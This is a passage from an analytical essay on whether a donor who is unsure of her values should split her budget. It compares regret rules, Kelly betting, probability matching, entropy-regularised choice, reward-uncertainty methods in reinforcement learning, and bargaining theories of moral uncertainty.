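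Another weakness of minimax regret is that an option the donor would never choose can change what she does. Suppose a lobbying campaign becomes available that scores −2 under U1 and 2 under U2. The best possible score under U2 is now 2, so with equal scales an allocation x has a regret of 1+x if U2 is right. Her larger regret is now smallest at x = 0, where it is 1, so she moves half her budget from health to climate. She still rejects the campaign, because it would leave her with a regret of 3 if U1 is right.

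As the table shows, sharing lowers V by a small amount only when the two causes are nearly equal in expected value. With equal scales, none of these rules lowers V by more than 0.01. With U2's scale tripled, they lower it by 0.24 to 0.72, because credences of 51% and 49% no longer make the causes nearly equal in expected value.

### Betting for several selves

Garrabrant defends proportional allocation in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, from the same series as his case for Thompson sampling. He imagines that he has $100 and can bet any amount of it, at even odds, on either side of a coin that he believes has a 60% chance of landing heads. If he bets everything on heads, he ends with $200 or nothing. A dollar he has only if the coin lands heads is worth 1.5 times as much to him as a dollar he has only if it lands tails, so he maximises his expected money by betting the whole $100 on heads.

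He then describes the bet as deciding for two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. He suggests that the tails self may rightfully own 40% of the money, and that betting all $100 on heads takes that share for the sake of a larger total. If each self controls his own share, the heads self puts $60 on heads and the tails self puts $40 on tails. The bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, so Garrabrant ends with $120 if the coin lands heads and $80 if it lands tails.

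That is also the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth. With a net bet of b on heads, this is 0.6·log(100+b) + 0.4·log(100−b), which is highest when 0.6/(100+b) = 0.4/(100−b), so b = 20. Gamblers call this rule Kelly betting and usually defend it by its results over long runs of bets. In the long run, a bettor who departs from the rule will almost certainly end up poorer than one who follows it. For example, someone who stakes everything on each flip of this coin has a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten flips, although his expected wealth is $619. This argument applies only if the bettor can stake his winnings again, and the donor cannot reinvest the malaria cases she prevents. Garrabrant intends his own argument to hold even for a single bet.

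Much of its appeal comes from what he calls compositionality, which means that one person who averages two beliefs and holds all the money bets the same as two people who each hold half of it and act on their own beliefs. His friend Kelly also has $100 but believes the coin has a 90% chance of landing tails, so by the same rule she makes a net bet of $80 on tails. Another friend, Marge, has $200 and thinks Garrabrant and Kelly are equally likely to be right. Her probability of tails is therefore 65%, the average of their 40% and 90%. She puts $130 on tails and $70 on heads, a net bet of $60 on tails. Garrabrant's $20 on heads and Kelly's $80 on tails also add up to a net bet of $60 on tails.

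All-in betting lacks this property. Marge would put $200 on tails, while Garrabrant's $100 on heads and Kelly's $100 on tails would cancel out. A Kelly bettor with wealth W who gives heads a probability of q makes a net bet of W·(2q−1) on heads. This bet is linear in q, so the bet at the average belief is the average of the bets. An all-in bet jumps from −W when q is below 1/2 to +W when q is above it, so the bet at the average belief can differ from the average of the bets. Garrabrant compares all-in betting with majority rule, where the outcome can depend on who belongs to which voting bloc.

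The match also holds after new evidence. Suppose the coin lands heads, leaving Garrabrant with $120, Kelly with $20 and Marge with $140. Garrabrant gave heads a probability of 60% and Kelly gave it 10%, so Marge now thinks Garrabrant is six times as likely as Kelly to be right, and her probability of heads rises to 37/70, or about 53%. On the next flip she bets a net $8 on heads. Garrabrant bets $24 on heads and Kelly bets $16 on tails, which again adds up to Marge's bet. The friends' wealth is in the ratio 6 to 1, the same as the odds Marge now gives their beliefs.

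Two donors have £100 each, and their credences in the health hypothesis are 0.6 and 0.1. If they give proportionally, they send £70 to health between them. A foundation with their combined £200 and their average credence of 0.35 would also send £70. If each gave everything to a single cause, the first donor would give £100 to health and the second £100 to climate, but the foundation would give all £200 to climate.

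The all-in rule may not be at fault here. Marge takes into account that each of her friends is as likely to be right as the other, which the friends themselves ignore. If they considered it too, each would give tails a probability of 65% and bet $100 on it, and their bets would add up to hers. All-in choices therefore depend on how people group themselves only when the people keep disagreeing. Real donors often do, and a group of them may well want a rule that nobody can exploit by changing who is in the group. The argument is weaker for a single donor who is unsure of her values, because neither of her hypotheses is a future self who could own part of her money.

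Garrabrant also considers a bookmaker who pays only 95 cents on each winning dollar. In this case, the logarithmic rule gives a different result from simple proportional shares. If the two selves bet $60 and $40 on opposite sides, they end with $117 after heads or $78 after tails. A single bet of $17.89 on heads also leaves $117 after heads, but leaves $82.11 after tails. The logarithmic rule selects this bet because it optimises the combined result rather than giving each self a sum to spend alone. Armstrong's compromise squares allow a similar improvement. A robot that can jump between squares and splits its time 51/49 between left and right averages 0.51 under U1 and 0.49 under U2. Under the logarithmic rule, it would divide its time between the two compromise squares and average 0.612 under U1 and 0.588 under U2.

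Some gamblers bet only half of what the Kelly rule recommends. Garrabrant explains this as a merger of two agents who each hold half the money. One makes the full Kelly bet, and the other trusts the market and bets nothing. A donor who distrusts her own credences could do something similar by dividing half her budget according to p and the other half evenly. At p = 0.51 this hardly changes the split, but at p = 0.9 it lowers the share for health from 90% to 70%.

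### Guessing and giving

Psychologists have long studied proportional choice, which they call probability matching, as an example of bad reasoning. Suppose that one of two buttons wins on 70% of trials and the other on the remaining 30%, in random order. Someone who always presses the first button wins 70% of the time, while someone who presses it on 70% of trials wins only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If the better button wins with probability p, matching lowers the success rate by (1−p)·(2p−1), which is largest at p = 0.75 and falls to about 0.01 at p = 0.51.

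Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, ran four preregistered experiments on how people and baboons handle such tasks. In the first, people made 240 choices among shapes and earned money for each correct one. Some participants chose between two shapes, one of which paid out 70% of the time. Others chose among three, where one paid out 70% of the time and the other two 15% each. On average, people chose the best shape about 70% of the time in the first 60 trials. By halfway through, the figure was clearly above 70%, and it rose faster with three shapes than with two. Guinea baboons mostly chose the best shape even when there were only two. Saldana and colleagues think people match because they are looking for a pattern, and give up when the search becomes too hard.

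A search for patterns may not fully explain matching. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James found that people kept matching even when they could not identify or exploit a pattern. But many of them rated always choosing the likelier outcome as the better strategy once someone described it to them. So matching seems to be a first reaction that people often abandon on reflection. If the wish to split a charitable budget is the same reaction in another setting, it is weak evidence against maximising V.

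An evolutionary explanation is that the reaction suits a different problem. *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) describes a population in which every individual chooses between two actions. In 70% of seasons the first action yields three offspring and the second none, and in the other 30% the reverse is true. If everybody takes the first action, the population dies out in the first bad season. If each individual takes it with probability f, the population multiplies by 3f in a good season and by 3(1−f) in a bad one. Its long-run growth depends on 0.7·log f + 0.3·log(1−f), and is fastest at f = 0.7. This is the logarithmic rule again, and as with Kelly betting it depends on results that multiply. It also requires bad seasons to hit everyone at once. If each individual faced a separate risk, a population that always took the first action would grow by a factor of 2.1 every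 season.

Lo and colleagues tested the model on 82 volunteers, each of whom made 200 paid guesses about which of two film stars' pictures would appear next. One picture had a 70% chance each time. The evolutionary model predicts matching for participants who earned two virtual dollars for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. It predicts always guessing the more likely star for those who earned two for a correct guess and one for a wrong one. Always guessing the more likely star maximises expected earnings under both schemes. Participants randomised more under the first scheme, as the model predicts. Those who had taken classes in probability and statistics also randomised more than the others, so ignorance of probability cannot be the main cause.

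The objection's arithmetic applies exactly to a donor with linear returns. If she sets x = p, her V is p² + (1−p)², and appealing to fairness between hypotheses does not change that. But a guesser who matches over many trials is almost certain to do worse, not just worse on average. Over 1,000 trials at 70/30, always choosing the likelier outcome gets about 700 right and matching gets about 580, with a negligible chance that matching comes out ahead. Matching adds no safety, so even a very cautious guesser should stop doing it. The donor's pounds do not average out like this, because the same unknown fact determines whether each pound does good. When p = 0.51, a 51/49 split lowers V by about 0.01 and removes nearly all the risk of an all-in gift. The guessing experiments are not evidence about whether that reduction in risk is worth the loss.

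The objection applies in full to a donor who picks one cause at random, as a Thompson sampler would. She gives up the same 0.01 in expectation but still ends with everything or nothing, so she accepts the loss without reducing her risk. The objection also has some force against a donor who splits her budget in each of many unrelated choices and cares only about the total. With calibrated credences of 0.7 and 1,000 choices, she would almost certainly do better by going all-in each time. With credences of 0.51, the expected gain from going all-in is only about ten budgets' worth of good in a thousand, and splitting would still produce the larger total about one time in four.

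### Soft choice

Computer scientists who train programs by trial and error often want the program to vary its behaviour, and they commonly add a bonus for spreading probability over several options. If π is the probability of choosing the first of two options, the agent maximises

π·V1 + (1−π)·V2 + β·H

H is the entropy of the choice, −π·log π − (1−π)·log(1−π), which is zero when the agent is certain to pick one option and largest when each has a probability of 1/2. The number β sets the size of the bonus. A small increase in π changes the first two terms at a rate of V1 − V2 and changes the bonus at a rate of −β·log(π/(1−π)). These cancel out when

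π/(1−π) = exp((V1 − V2)/β)

An agent that follows this formula chooses probabilistically, with odds that depend on the difference in V relative to β. The donor can give health a share π of her budget, with V1 and V2 as the values of giving the whole budget to one cause or the other.

| β | p = 0.51, equal scales | p = 0.9, equal scales | p = 0.51, U2's scale tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
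| 0.1 | 0.55 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| 0.001 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

When the donor's credence in health is 0.51, V1 − V2 is only 0.02, so the split is close to even unless β is also tiny. At β = 0.1 she divides her money 55/45, but she gives health almost everything when her credence in it is 0.9. Soft choice therefore makes her share mostly when sharing loses little expected value, which neither maximin nor minimax regret does. However, it does not solve the problem of units, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, and the donor's values do not determine β.

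*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a more general version, in which the agent is penalised for departing from a reference policy. The best policy multiplies each option's reference probability by exp(V/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Every option with a nonzero reference probability therefore keeps a nonzero probability, however bad it is. If the donor adds a third charity that is useless on both hypotheses, and gives all three the same reference probability, soft choice gives the third charity 23% of her money at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.1.

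A small β avoids this waste but brings back concentration. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why, for language models that earn a reward only when an answer is correct. Comparing two policies involves how far each has moved from the original model and how often each is correct, and only the difference in correctness is divided by β. When β is small enough, the more accurate policy scores higher, however far it has moved. If the model cannot reproduce the ideal spread of correct answers, training then tends towards policies that give a narrow range of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure towards concentration to the averaging of reward itself, and the penalty only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome. Rare outcomes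 then count for more, and the policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. For the donor's two all-in gifts, with values of 0.51 and 0.49, this is proportional allocation. With values of 0.51 and 1.47, health would get 26%.

In some problems random choice is best even without a bonus. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. An agent that always opens the left jar may never find it. Suppose the agent opens the left jar with probability π on every attempt, with no memory of earlier ones, and the cookie is there with probability p. The expected number of attempts is p/π + (1−p)/(1−π), which is smallest when the odds of opening the left jar are the square root of the odds that the cookie is in it. At p = 0.7, the best π is 0.60 and the search takes 1.92 attempts on average. Setting π equal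 to p takes exactly 2, and so does choosing each jar half the time. An agent with a memory would do better by trying the other jar after a failure. The donor does not have this reason to randomise, because she gets no signal when she has found the right cause.

Eysenbach and Levine also prove that soft choice solves a maximin problem in which an opponent picks the reward function from a particular set. With β = 1 and rewards of 2 and 1, the opponent picks a number q between 0 and 1, which adds a bonus of −log q to the first reward and −log(1−q) to the second. Raising q reduces the first bonus and increases the second, so an agent that predictably chose one option would lose most of its bonus. The agent does best by choosing the first option with odds of e to 1, or 73% of the time. The proof shows what soft choice protects against, but the set of rewards is built to fit the entropy bonus,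 and the donor has no reason to think her uncertainty about value has this form.

### Pessimistic averaging

The same exponential formula can also describe caution about which hypothesis is right. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study language models trained on a learned estimate of what people prefer. A model can exploit errors in the estimate, so developers often train several reward models and lower the score of any response on which they disagree. Hahami and colleagues derive one way of doing this from an imaginary opponent who may change the probabilities of the possible rewards, but pays a cost of β for each unit of distance from the original probabilities. The opponent's best move is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which is soft choice with the sign reversed. The response's score then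 becomes

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average under the original probabilities. As β grows, changing the probabilities becomes too expensive and the score approaches the ordinary average. As β shrinks to zero, the score approaches the lowest possible reward. Expected utility and maximin are therefore the two ends of one scale.

Suppose the donor scores her divisions this way. An all-in gift to health has a reward of 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 with probability 0.49. At β = 1 the opponent raises the probability of 0 from 0.49 to 0.72, and the score is 0.39 instead of 0.51. An even split scores 0.5 whatever the opponent does. With equal scales, the best division works out as

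x = 1/2 + (β/2)·log(p/(1−p))

up to a maximum of 1. At p = 0.51 this is 0.52 for β = 1 and 0.70 for β = 10, and she goes all-in once β reaches 25. With U2's scale tripled, x starts from the maximin answer of 0.75 when β is close to zero, falls to 0.49 at β = 1, and reaches the expected-utility answer of 0 at about 2.8. Unlike maximin, the rule responds to credence whenever β is above zero. But a large β now brings the donor closer to maximising V, whereas in soft choice a large β brings her closer to an even split.

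Developers often use a simpler formula, the average reward minus some multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that this is exact when the possible rewards follow a normal distribution and the multiple is 1/(2β). The donor's rewards of 1 and 0 are far from normally distributed. For the all-in gift at β = 1, the simple formula gives 0.385, close to the exact score of 0.389. At β = 0.1 it gives −0.74, which is below the lowest possible reward of 0, while the exact score is 0.07. Both formulas rely on credences that track real uncertainty, so this kind of pessimism does not help a donor who is confidently wrong.

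### Training with several reward functions

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a policy to divide its choices without an entropy bonus. Standard policy-gradient training samples actions, scores each by its average reward, and makes the better ones more probable. With several candidate reward functions, this amounts to maximising V. The paper's method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), instead keeps the reward functions separate, each with its own probability, and scores a whole set of sampled actions together. In the main version, the set's score under each reward function is that of its best action, and ROSA averages these scores over the reward functions.

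Suppose that each of two reward functions pays 1 for a different action and 0 for anything else, and that the policy chooses the action favoured by U1 with probability x. A set of two actions includes at least one success under U1 with probability 1−(1−x)², and under U2 with probability 1−x². The objective is

p·[1−(1−x)²] + (1−p)·[1−x²]

and it is highest at x = p. With n actions in the set, the odds x/(1−x) become the odds p/(1−p) raised to the power 1/(n−1), so larger sets make the policy more even-handed. At p = 0.9, x is 0.9 with two actions and 0.58 with eight.

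Sharing helps here because a second copy of the same action adds nothing to the set's best score. ROSA builds diminishing returns into the task, so it does not conflict with the all-in result for linear returns. If p is 0.7 and only the best of two attempts counts, sharing scores 0.79 and always taking the likelier action scores 0.70. With a single attempt, sharing scores 0.58, as in the button experiment. GX-Chen and colleagues write that their method gives diversity "without sacrificing expected reward", which is true when the reward functions are equally probable, but not in this case.

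The method also doesn't guarantee every hypothesis a share. When the credences are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the best policy for sets of two never takes the action favoured by the third hypothesis, while the best policy for sets of eight takes it 24% of the time.

In their first experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small network to output whole numbers under two opposed reward functions. One gave +1 if every number had the same parity as the last number in the prompt, −1 if every number had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The other reversed the signs. The average reward was therefore zero for every possible answer, and standard policy gradient produced the same results as the untrained network. Adding a bonus for diversity did not help. With ROSA, the network learned to give unmixed answers of both kinds, so a single answer satisfied a given reward function about half the time,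 and larger samples usually included one that did. However, the two reward functions were exactly tied. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the average rewards for the two kinds of unmixed answer would be +0.02 and −0.02, and policy gradient would have a faint signal in favour of the first.

Another experiment used six reward functions, weighted 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, that agreed on the best action in some situations but not in others. Policy gradient with a small entropy bonus converged on the functions with the highest weights. With a large bonus, it covered more functions but often took actions that were bad under all six. The policy trained with ROSA covered all six roughly in proportion to their weights.

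They also trained Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, on mathematics problems with four equally weighted reward functions. Each function gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer in a different length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. After standard training, most answers had between 400 and 1,600 characters. After training with ROSA, the model produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate overall.

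In the experiment closest to the donor's problem, eight judges each rewarded answers that matched their own target. Six, three or one of them had the correct target, depending on the level of error, and the model did not know which judges to trust. ROSA did better at all three levels than standard policy gradient and pessimistic methods, including one that used the lowest of the eight rewards. The lowest reward is a poor guide here because no answer can satisfy all eight judges if any two have different targets. Models trained with ROSA on these noisy judges also did better on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, where a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was correct. That measure suits ROSA, which trains for the best of several attempts, whereas the donor has only one budget to spend.

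## Bargaining between moral theories over one budget

Jane intends to give away her fortune but is torn between two moral theories. Under one, she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and under the other, she should support soup kitchens in her own town. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who call this case Torn Up, think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences. A logarithmic or worst-case rule would also divide it, as a side effect of how the rule combines scores. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead treat each theory as a party with a claim to part of the money.

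### Splitting by credence

Their principle, Proportionality, is that someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. It suits Torn Up well because the pills and the soup kitchens neither help nor hinder each other, and because this choice is one of the most important Jane will face on either theory.

Lloyd argues that no earlier theory of moral uncertainty reliably supports such a split. For his donor, who is split 60/40 between global health and future generations, My Favourite Theory sends everything to health, and so does a close relative, My Favourite Option, which picks the option most likely to be the best one. To apply Maximise Expected Choice-Worthiness, he supposes that under each theory a dollar does five times as much good at the favoured charity as at the other. If h% of the money goes to health, V is

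0.6·(100 + 4h) + 0.4·(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

which is highest at h = 100. The proportional split scores 308 and giving everything to health scores 340, so the split gives up about 9% of the attainable value.

People also split their money where they have no good reason to. Lloyd mentions that savers offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar savers offered one bond fund and four share funds often put only a fifth into bonds. He replies that his intuition about the charitable split survives reflection far better than any intuition he has for splitting over uncertain facts. That is one philosopher's report, and Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that not everyone shares the intuition. The intuition gives some reason to look for a theory that supports splitting, but the theory will need support from other cases too.

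### Where a plain split fails

Many choices cannot be divided. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' Trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man named George into its path, killing him. You have 10% credence in a theory that tells you to push him and 90% in a theory that forbids it. Proportionality cannot guide this choice, because you either push George or you don't. Even dangling his legs over the track would fully violate his rights.

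In other cases a split is possible but disastrous. In Mining Safari, for example, ten giraffes are in Shaft A and twenty canaries are in Shaft B, and both shafts are flooding. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside it but drowns those in the other. Blocking neither leaves six giraffes and twelve canaries alive. Partly blocking both washes debris into the shafts and kills every animal. You are equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which all these lives count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's life counts a quarter as much as a giraffe's.

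| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

The survivors in the story would actually score 18 and 9 if you blocked neither shaft, but the argument works with either pair of numbers. If you gave half your bricks to each view, you would partly block both shafts, which ranks last on both views.

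In Procreation, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people improves the world, and anti-natalism, on which creating people gravely wrongs them. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or malaria nets. If f, c and m are their shares of her money, the two theories score the result as

U1 = 10f − 10c + 3m

U2 = −10f + 10c + 3m

An even split between fertility and contraception scores 0 on both theories, because the extra births and the prevented births cancel out. Spending everything on nets scores 3 on both. But suppose a separate representative of each theory controlled half the money. If the anti-natalist bought nets, the utilitarian would score 6.5 by funding fertility and only 3 by buying nets. If the anti-natalist funded contraception, the utilitarian would score 0 by funding fertility and −3.5 by buying nets. Fertility is the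 better choice for the utilitarian either way, and contraception is the better choice for the anti-natalist by the same reasoning. So they waste Jane's fortune on causes that cancel out, although both would prefer to spend it all on nets.

### A marketplace of theories

Two people in this position could sign a contract to buy nets, and Kaczmarek and colleagues build their Moral Marketplace Theory on that idea. The agent imagines a representative for each moral theory, whose preferences match the theory's ranking of outcomes, and gives each a share of her resources equal to her credence in the theory. She then works out what would happen if each spent its share as its own theory recommends. That outcome is the disagreement point, d, which the parties get if they reach no agreement. Next she looks for contracts that both representatives prefer to d. If there are none, she acts on d. If there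 are several, she chooses the option a that maximises the product of the gains:

[U1(a) − U1(d)] × [U2(a) − U2(d)]

This is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, who proved in 1950 that it is the only solution to meet four conditions. Changing the units in which a party scores outcomes must not change the result. No available alternative may be better for one party and at least as good for the others. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen must not change the result. Maximising the product favours equal gains over unequal gains with the same total. Gains of 4 and 4 multiply to 16, while gains of 2 and 6 multiply to 12.

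In Torn Up, the representatives have nothing to trade, since any money one gains the other loses, so Jane splits her fortune by credence. In Procreation, d scores 0 on both theories, and the product is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is highest when all the money goes to nets. The agent never has to compare units across theories, because tripling every score under U2 merely triples every product. For the same reason, a theory cannot gain influence by assigning enormous stakes, so this approach resists fanaticism.

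With equal credences, maximising V also leads to the nets, assuming the units are comparable. The two approaches can give different answers when the credences differ. Suppose Jane has 70% credence in total utilitarianism. V is then 4f − 4c + 3m, so she should give everything to fertility. In the marketplace, the disagreement point puts 70% into fertility and 30% into contraception, which scores 4 for the utilitarian and −4 for the anti-natalist. The utilitarian will not agree to spend everything on nets, which would score only 3, but the two can agree to put about 34% into fertility and 66% into nets. This scores about 5.4 for the utilitarian and −1.4 for the anti-natalist. Both do better than they would without a contract, and the anti-natalist does much better than if everything went to fertility, which scores −10.

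Contracts also affect how demanding morality is. Another of their characters, also named George, has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car. He mostly believes that he may spend the money on himself, but has some credence in Singer's view that failing to save a child with it would be seriously wrong. Giving the money away is permissible on both views, so under moral uncertainty it seems he should give everything, however little he believes Singer. In the marketplace, the common-sense representative doesn't mind whether its share goes to charity or to the car. George may therefore give everything, or only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view.

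### Choices that cannot be divided

For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of deciding the choice equals the agent's credence in that representative's theory. Representatives can make contracts before the draw. In Mining Safari, leaving the decision to the draw has an expected score of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. A contract to block neither shaft scores 16 and 8, so they sign it. If a giraffe's life is worth the same on both views, V is 12.5 for blocking Shaft B and 12 for blocking neither, so a maximiser would let the giraffes drown. But the story implies scores of 18 and 9 for blocking neither, and with those the maximiser would also block neither.

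In Trolley the representatives have nothing to trade, so there is a 10% chance that you would push George. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which you take whichever option is most likely to win the draw, so you don't push George.

The second version loses most of what made bargaining attractive in a near-tie. If you have 51% credence that pushing George is slightly better and 49% that it is monstrous, and the theories have no other decision to trade, this version requires you to push him. A lead of two percentage points again decides the outcome, regardless of the stakes. An agent who maximises V would at least consider how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

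### Bargaining power instead of property

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already worked out a bargaining theory in which theories own nothing. Credence enters as an exponent, which works as bargaining power. The agent chooses the option that maximises

[U1(a) − U1(d)]^p × [U2(a) − U2(d)]^(1−p)

When d scores 0 on both hypotheses, this is the logarithmic rule. Dividing a theory into two versions doesn't change the result, because the versions' exponents add up to the original exponent. The rule therefore avoids a problem that My Favourite Theory has.

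Suppose three grants score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on the two hypotheses, and d scores (0, 0). Both this rule and maximising V pick the middle grant whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. At p = 0.8, a maximiser switches to the first grant, which scores nothing under U2. The bargainers instead give the first grant a weight of one third and the middle one two thirds, which scores 0.8 under U1 and about 0.47 under U2.

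One of their cases concerns Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more than the killing, and a common-sense theory, on which the reverse is true.

| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
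|---|---|---|
| Kill one, give to extinction prevention | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, give to extinction prevention | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, give to homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, give to homeless people | −10 | 10 |

Let d be −10 on both theories, the lowest score on either theory for any combination on the Pareto frontier. The second combination, letting two die and giving to extinction prevention, then gains 19 on each theory, so the product of its gains is 361. The first and last combinations each gain 20 on one theory and 0 on the other, so their products are zero. The bargainers therefore choose the second combination, which follows each theory on the issue that is more important according to that theory.

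But if Jenny makes the choices separately, no such exchange is possible. Each choice has only two options, and the theories favour different ones, so she flips a coin each time, and both theories average 0 instead of 9. An agent who maximises V reaches the good combination either way, because the two scores add. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In principle an agent should bargain over a complete plan for her life, but nobody can do that, and any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary.

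Their other main objection is about donations. James is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more, and at each charity, every extra pound does as much good as the last. With d at the worst score on each theory, the bargaining rule supports splitting his money in proportion to his credences. But it ranks tossing a coin weighted by those credences and giving everything to the winner just as highly, since each theory's average score is the same. People who want to split a donation would rarely accept the coin toss instead, so the rule doesn't capture their reason for splitting. They may believe that returns diminish, or the wish to split may be a mistake.

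The marketplace theory does not recommend the coin flip, because neither representative gains by replacing the split with it. But the split wins only because it is the default, not because it is safer by either theory's standards.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of Maximise Expected Choice-Worthiness. In the version published in 2024, they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

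### What happens without an agreement

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible disagreement points. One is a "random dictator", a lottery that selects each theory with a probability equal to its credence. Another, "anti-utopia", combines the lowest available score under each theory. A third is the outcome if the agent does nothing.

The choice of baseline can change the result, even when the baseline depends on an option that nobody would take. They imagine Abdullah, a grant-maker who is unsure whether only humans matter or all sentient animals do. Suppose he thinks the two views are equally likely. Cash transfers to poor communities score 10 on both views. Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals scores 15 if animals matter and 9 if they don't. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 and 0 respectively. If the baselines are the lowest scores on each view, they are 10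 and 0. Eradication scores 5 and 9 above these baselines, so it wins with a product of 45, while the other two grants have products of zero. Now add migraine research that involves injecting rats with random chemicals, which scores −50 and 0. The baselines become −50 and 0, and cash transfers win with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication. Abdullah can prevent this by taking the lowest scores only from options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the migraine research.

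Lloyd raises a different problem, about risk-averse theories. Suppose his donor's health theory scores a share x of the budget as √x, so that receiving 36% for certain is as good as a 60% chance of receiving everything. The future-generations theory's score still equals its share. With a random dictator as the disagreement point, the health theory accepts less to avoid the lottery, and gets about 50% of the money instead of 60%. With anti-utopia as the disagreement point, it gets 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get a smaller share because it is risk-averse.

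His own answer, also used in the marketplace theory, is to assign each theory its share of the budget from the start. Without an agreement, the health theory's 60% goes to whatever that theory recommends, regardless of its attitude to risk. The disagreement point then follows from the analogy with a market, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would pick whichever point gives the best verdicts.

The weak part of this answer is the assumption that each theory owns a share of the budget. A credence measures how likely a theory is to be right, and it takes a further argument to show that this gives the theory a right to money. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "builds in" Proportionality as the default, so its recommendation to split in Torn Up is no evidence for it. The best evidence for it comes from Procreation, where it improves on the plain split, but the maximiser also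 buys nets there when the credences are even.

### Lloyd's property rights theory

The two ownership theories differ mainly in how they choose among contracts. Nash's product requires every theory to follow expected utility theory when facts are uncertain, but some moral theories give extra weight to the worst outcome. Lloyd therefore uses only rankings. He considers the outcomes that are Pareto optimal and no worse for any theory than the disagreement point. For each of these outcomes, he calculates what fraction of them each theory ranks no higher than that outcome. He then picks the outcome whose lowest fraction is greatest, a rule he calls Position Maximin.

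Suppose there are three such outcomes. The first theory ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Z, Y, X, and the third Y, X, Z. No theory ranks Y last, so its lowest fraction is 2/3. X and Z each have a lowest fraction of 1/3, so Y wins. But if Z comes in three versions that every theory considers equally good, there are five outcomes. Z's lowest fraction is then 3/5 and Y's is 2/5, so Z wins. Variance normalisation had a similar weakness, since it also depended on how the agent counted options. Lloyd adopts the rule only tentatively and says that other solutions might serve his theory better.

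His theory deals with the grouping of decisions by allowing contracts about the future. In one example, an agent with equal credence in two theories spends 100 units now and another 100 later. The first theory places most value on a good available only now, and the second on a good available only later. If the money is split equally between the theories both times, each scores 750. If the first theory determines all the spending now and the second determines all of it later, each scores 1,100. An agent who follows this contract spends the whole budget on one theory each time, but treats the two equally over the whole period.

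Her credences may change in between, and Lloyd does not want the "dead hand" of old beliefs to bind her. At each decision, she should do whatever the theories would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence. This keeps her responsive to what she has learned, but a theory can then give up money now in return for a promise that a later change in her credences will cancel.

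Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a simpler reply to the problem of small worlds, which is that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should bargain over both, and she reaches the good combination. Only a dying person can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so other agents need not consider one. This sets a principled limit on what to bargain over, but it makes the right choice depend on the agent's ability to plan. If Jenny could consider only one decision at a time, she would have to toss coins again.

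Lloyd accepts that his theory is complicated and hard to apply, but replies that Maximise Expected Choice-Worthiness also becomes complicated once it covers theories without comparable units. He adds that people could follow a rough approximation in practice.

### Would the theories pay to learn the truth?

Moral inquiry looks like a problem for these theories. If each representative's budget depends on the agent's credence in its theory, then evidence that changes those credences also shifts money between representatives. A representative that expected to lose money would vote against the inquiry.

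Lloyd avoids this by making each representative certain that its own theory is true, so each expects any reliable inquiry to confirm that theory. In his example, the representatives of two theories with equal credence can agree on a compromise that scores 900 for each. If an infallible oracle first revealed which theory was true, the agent would spend everything on the good that theory ranks highest, for a score of 1,000. Both representatives will agree to consult the oracle as long as doing so lowers the score by less than 100, which is also the limit for an agent who maximises V.

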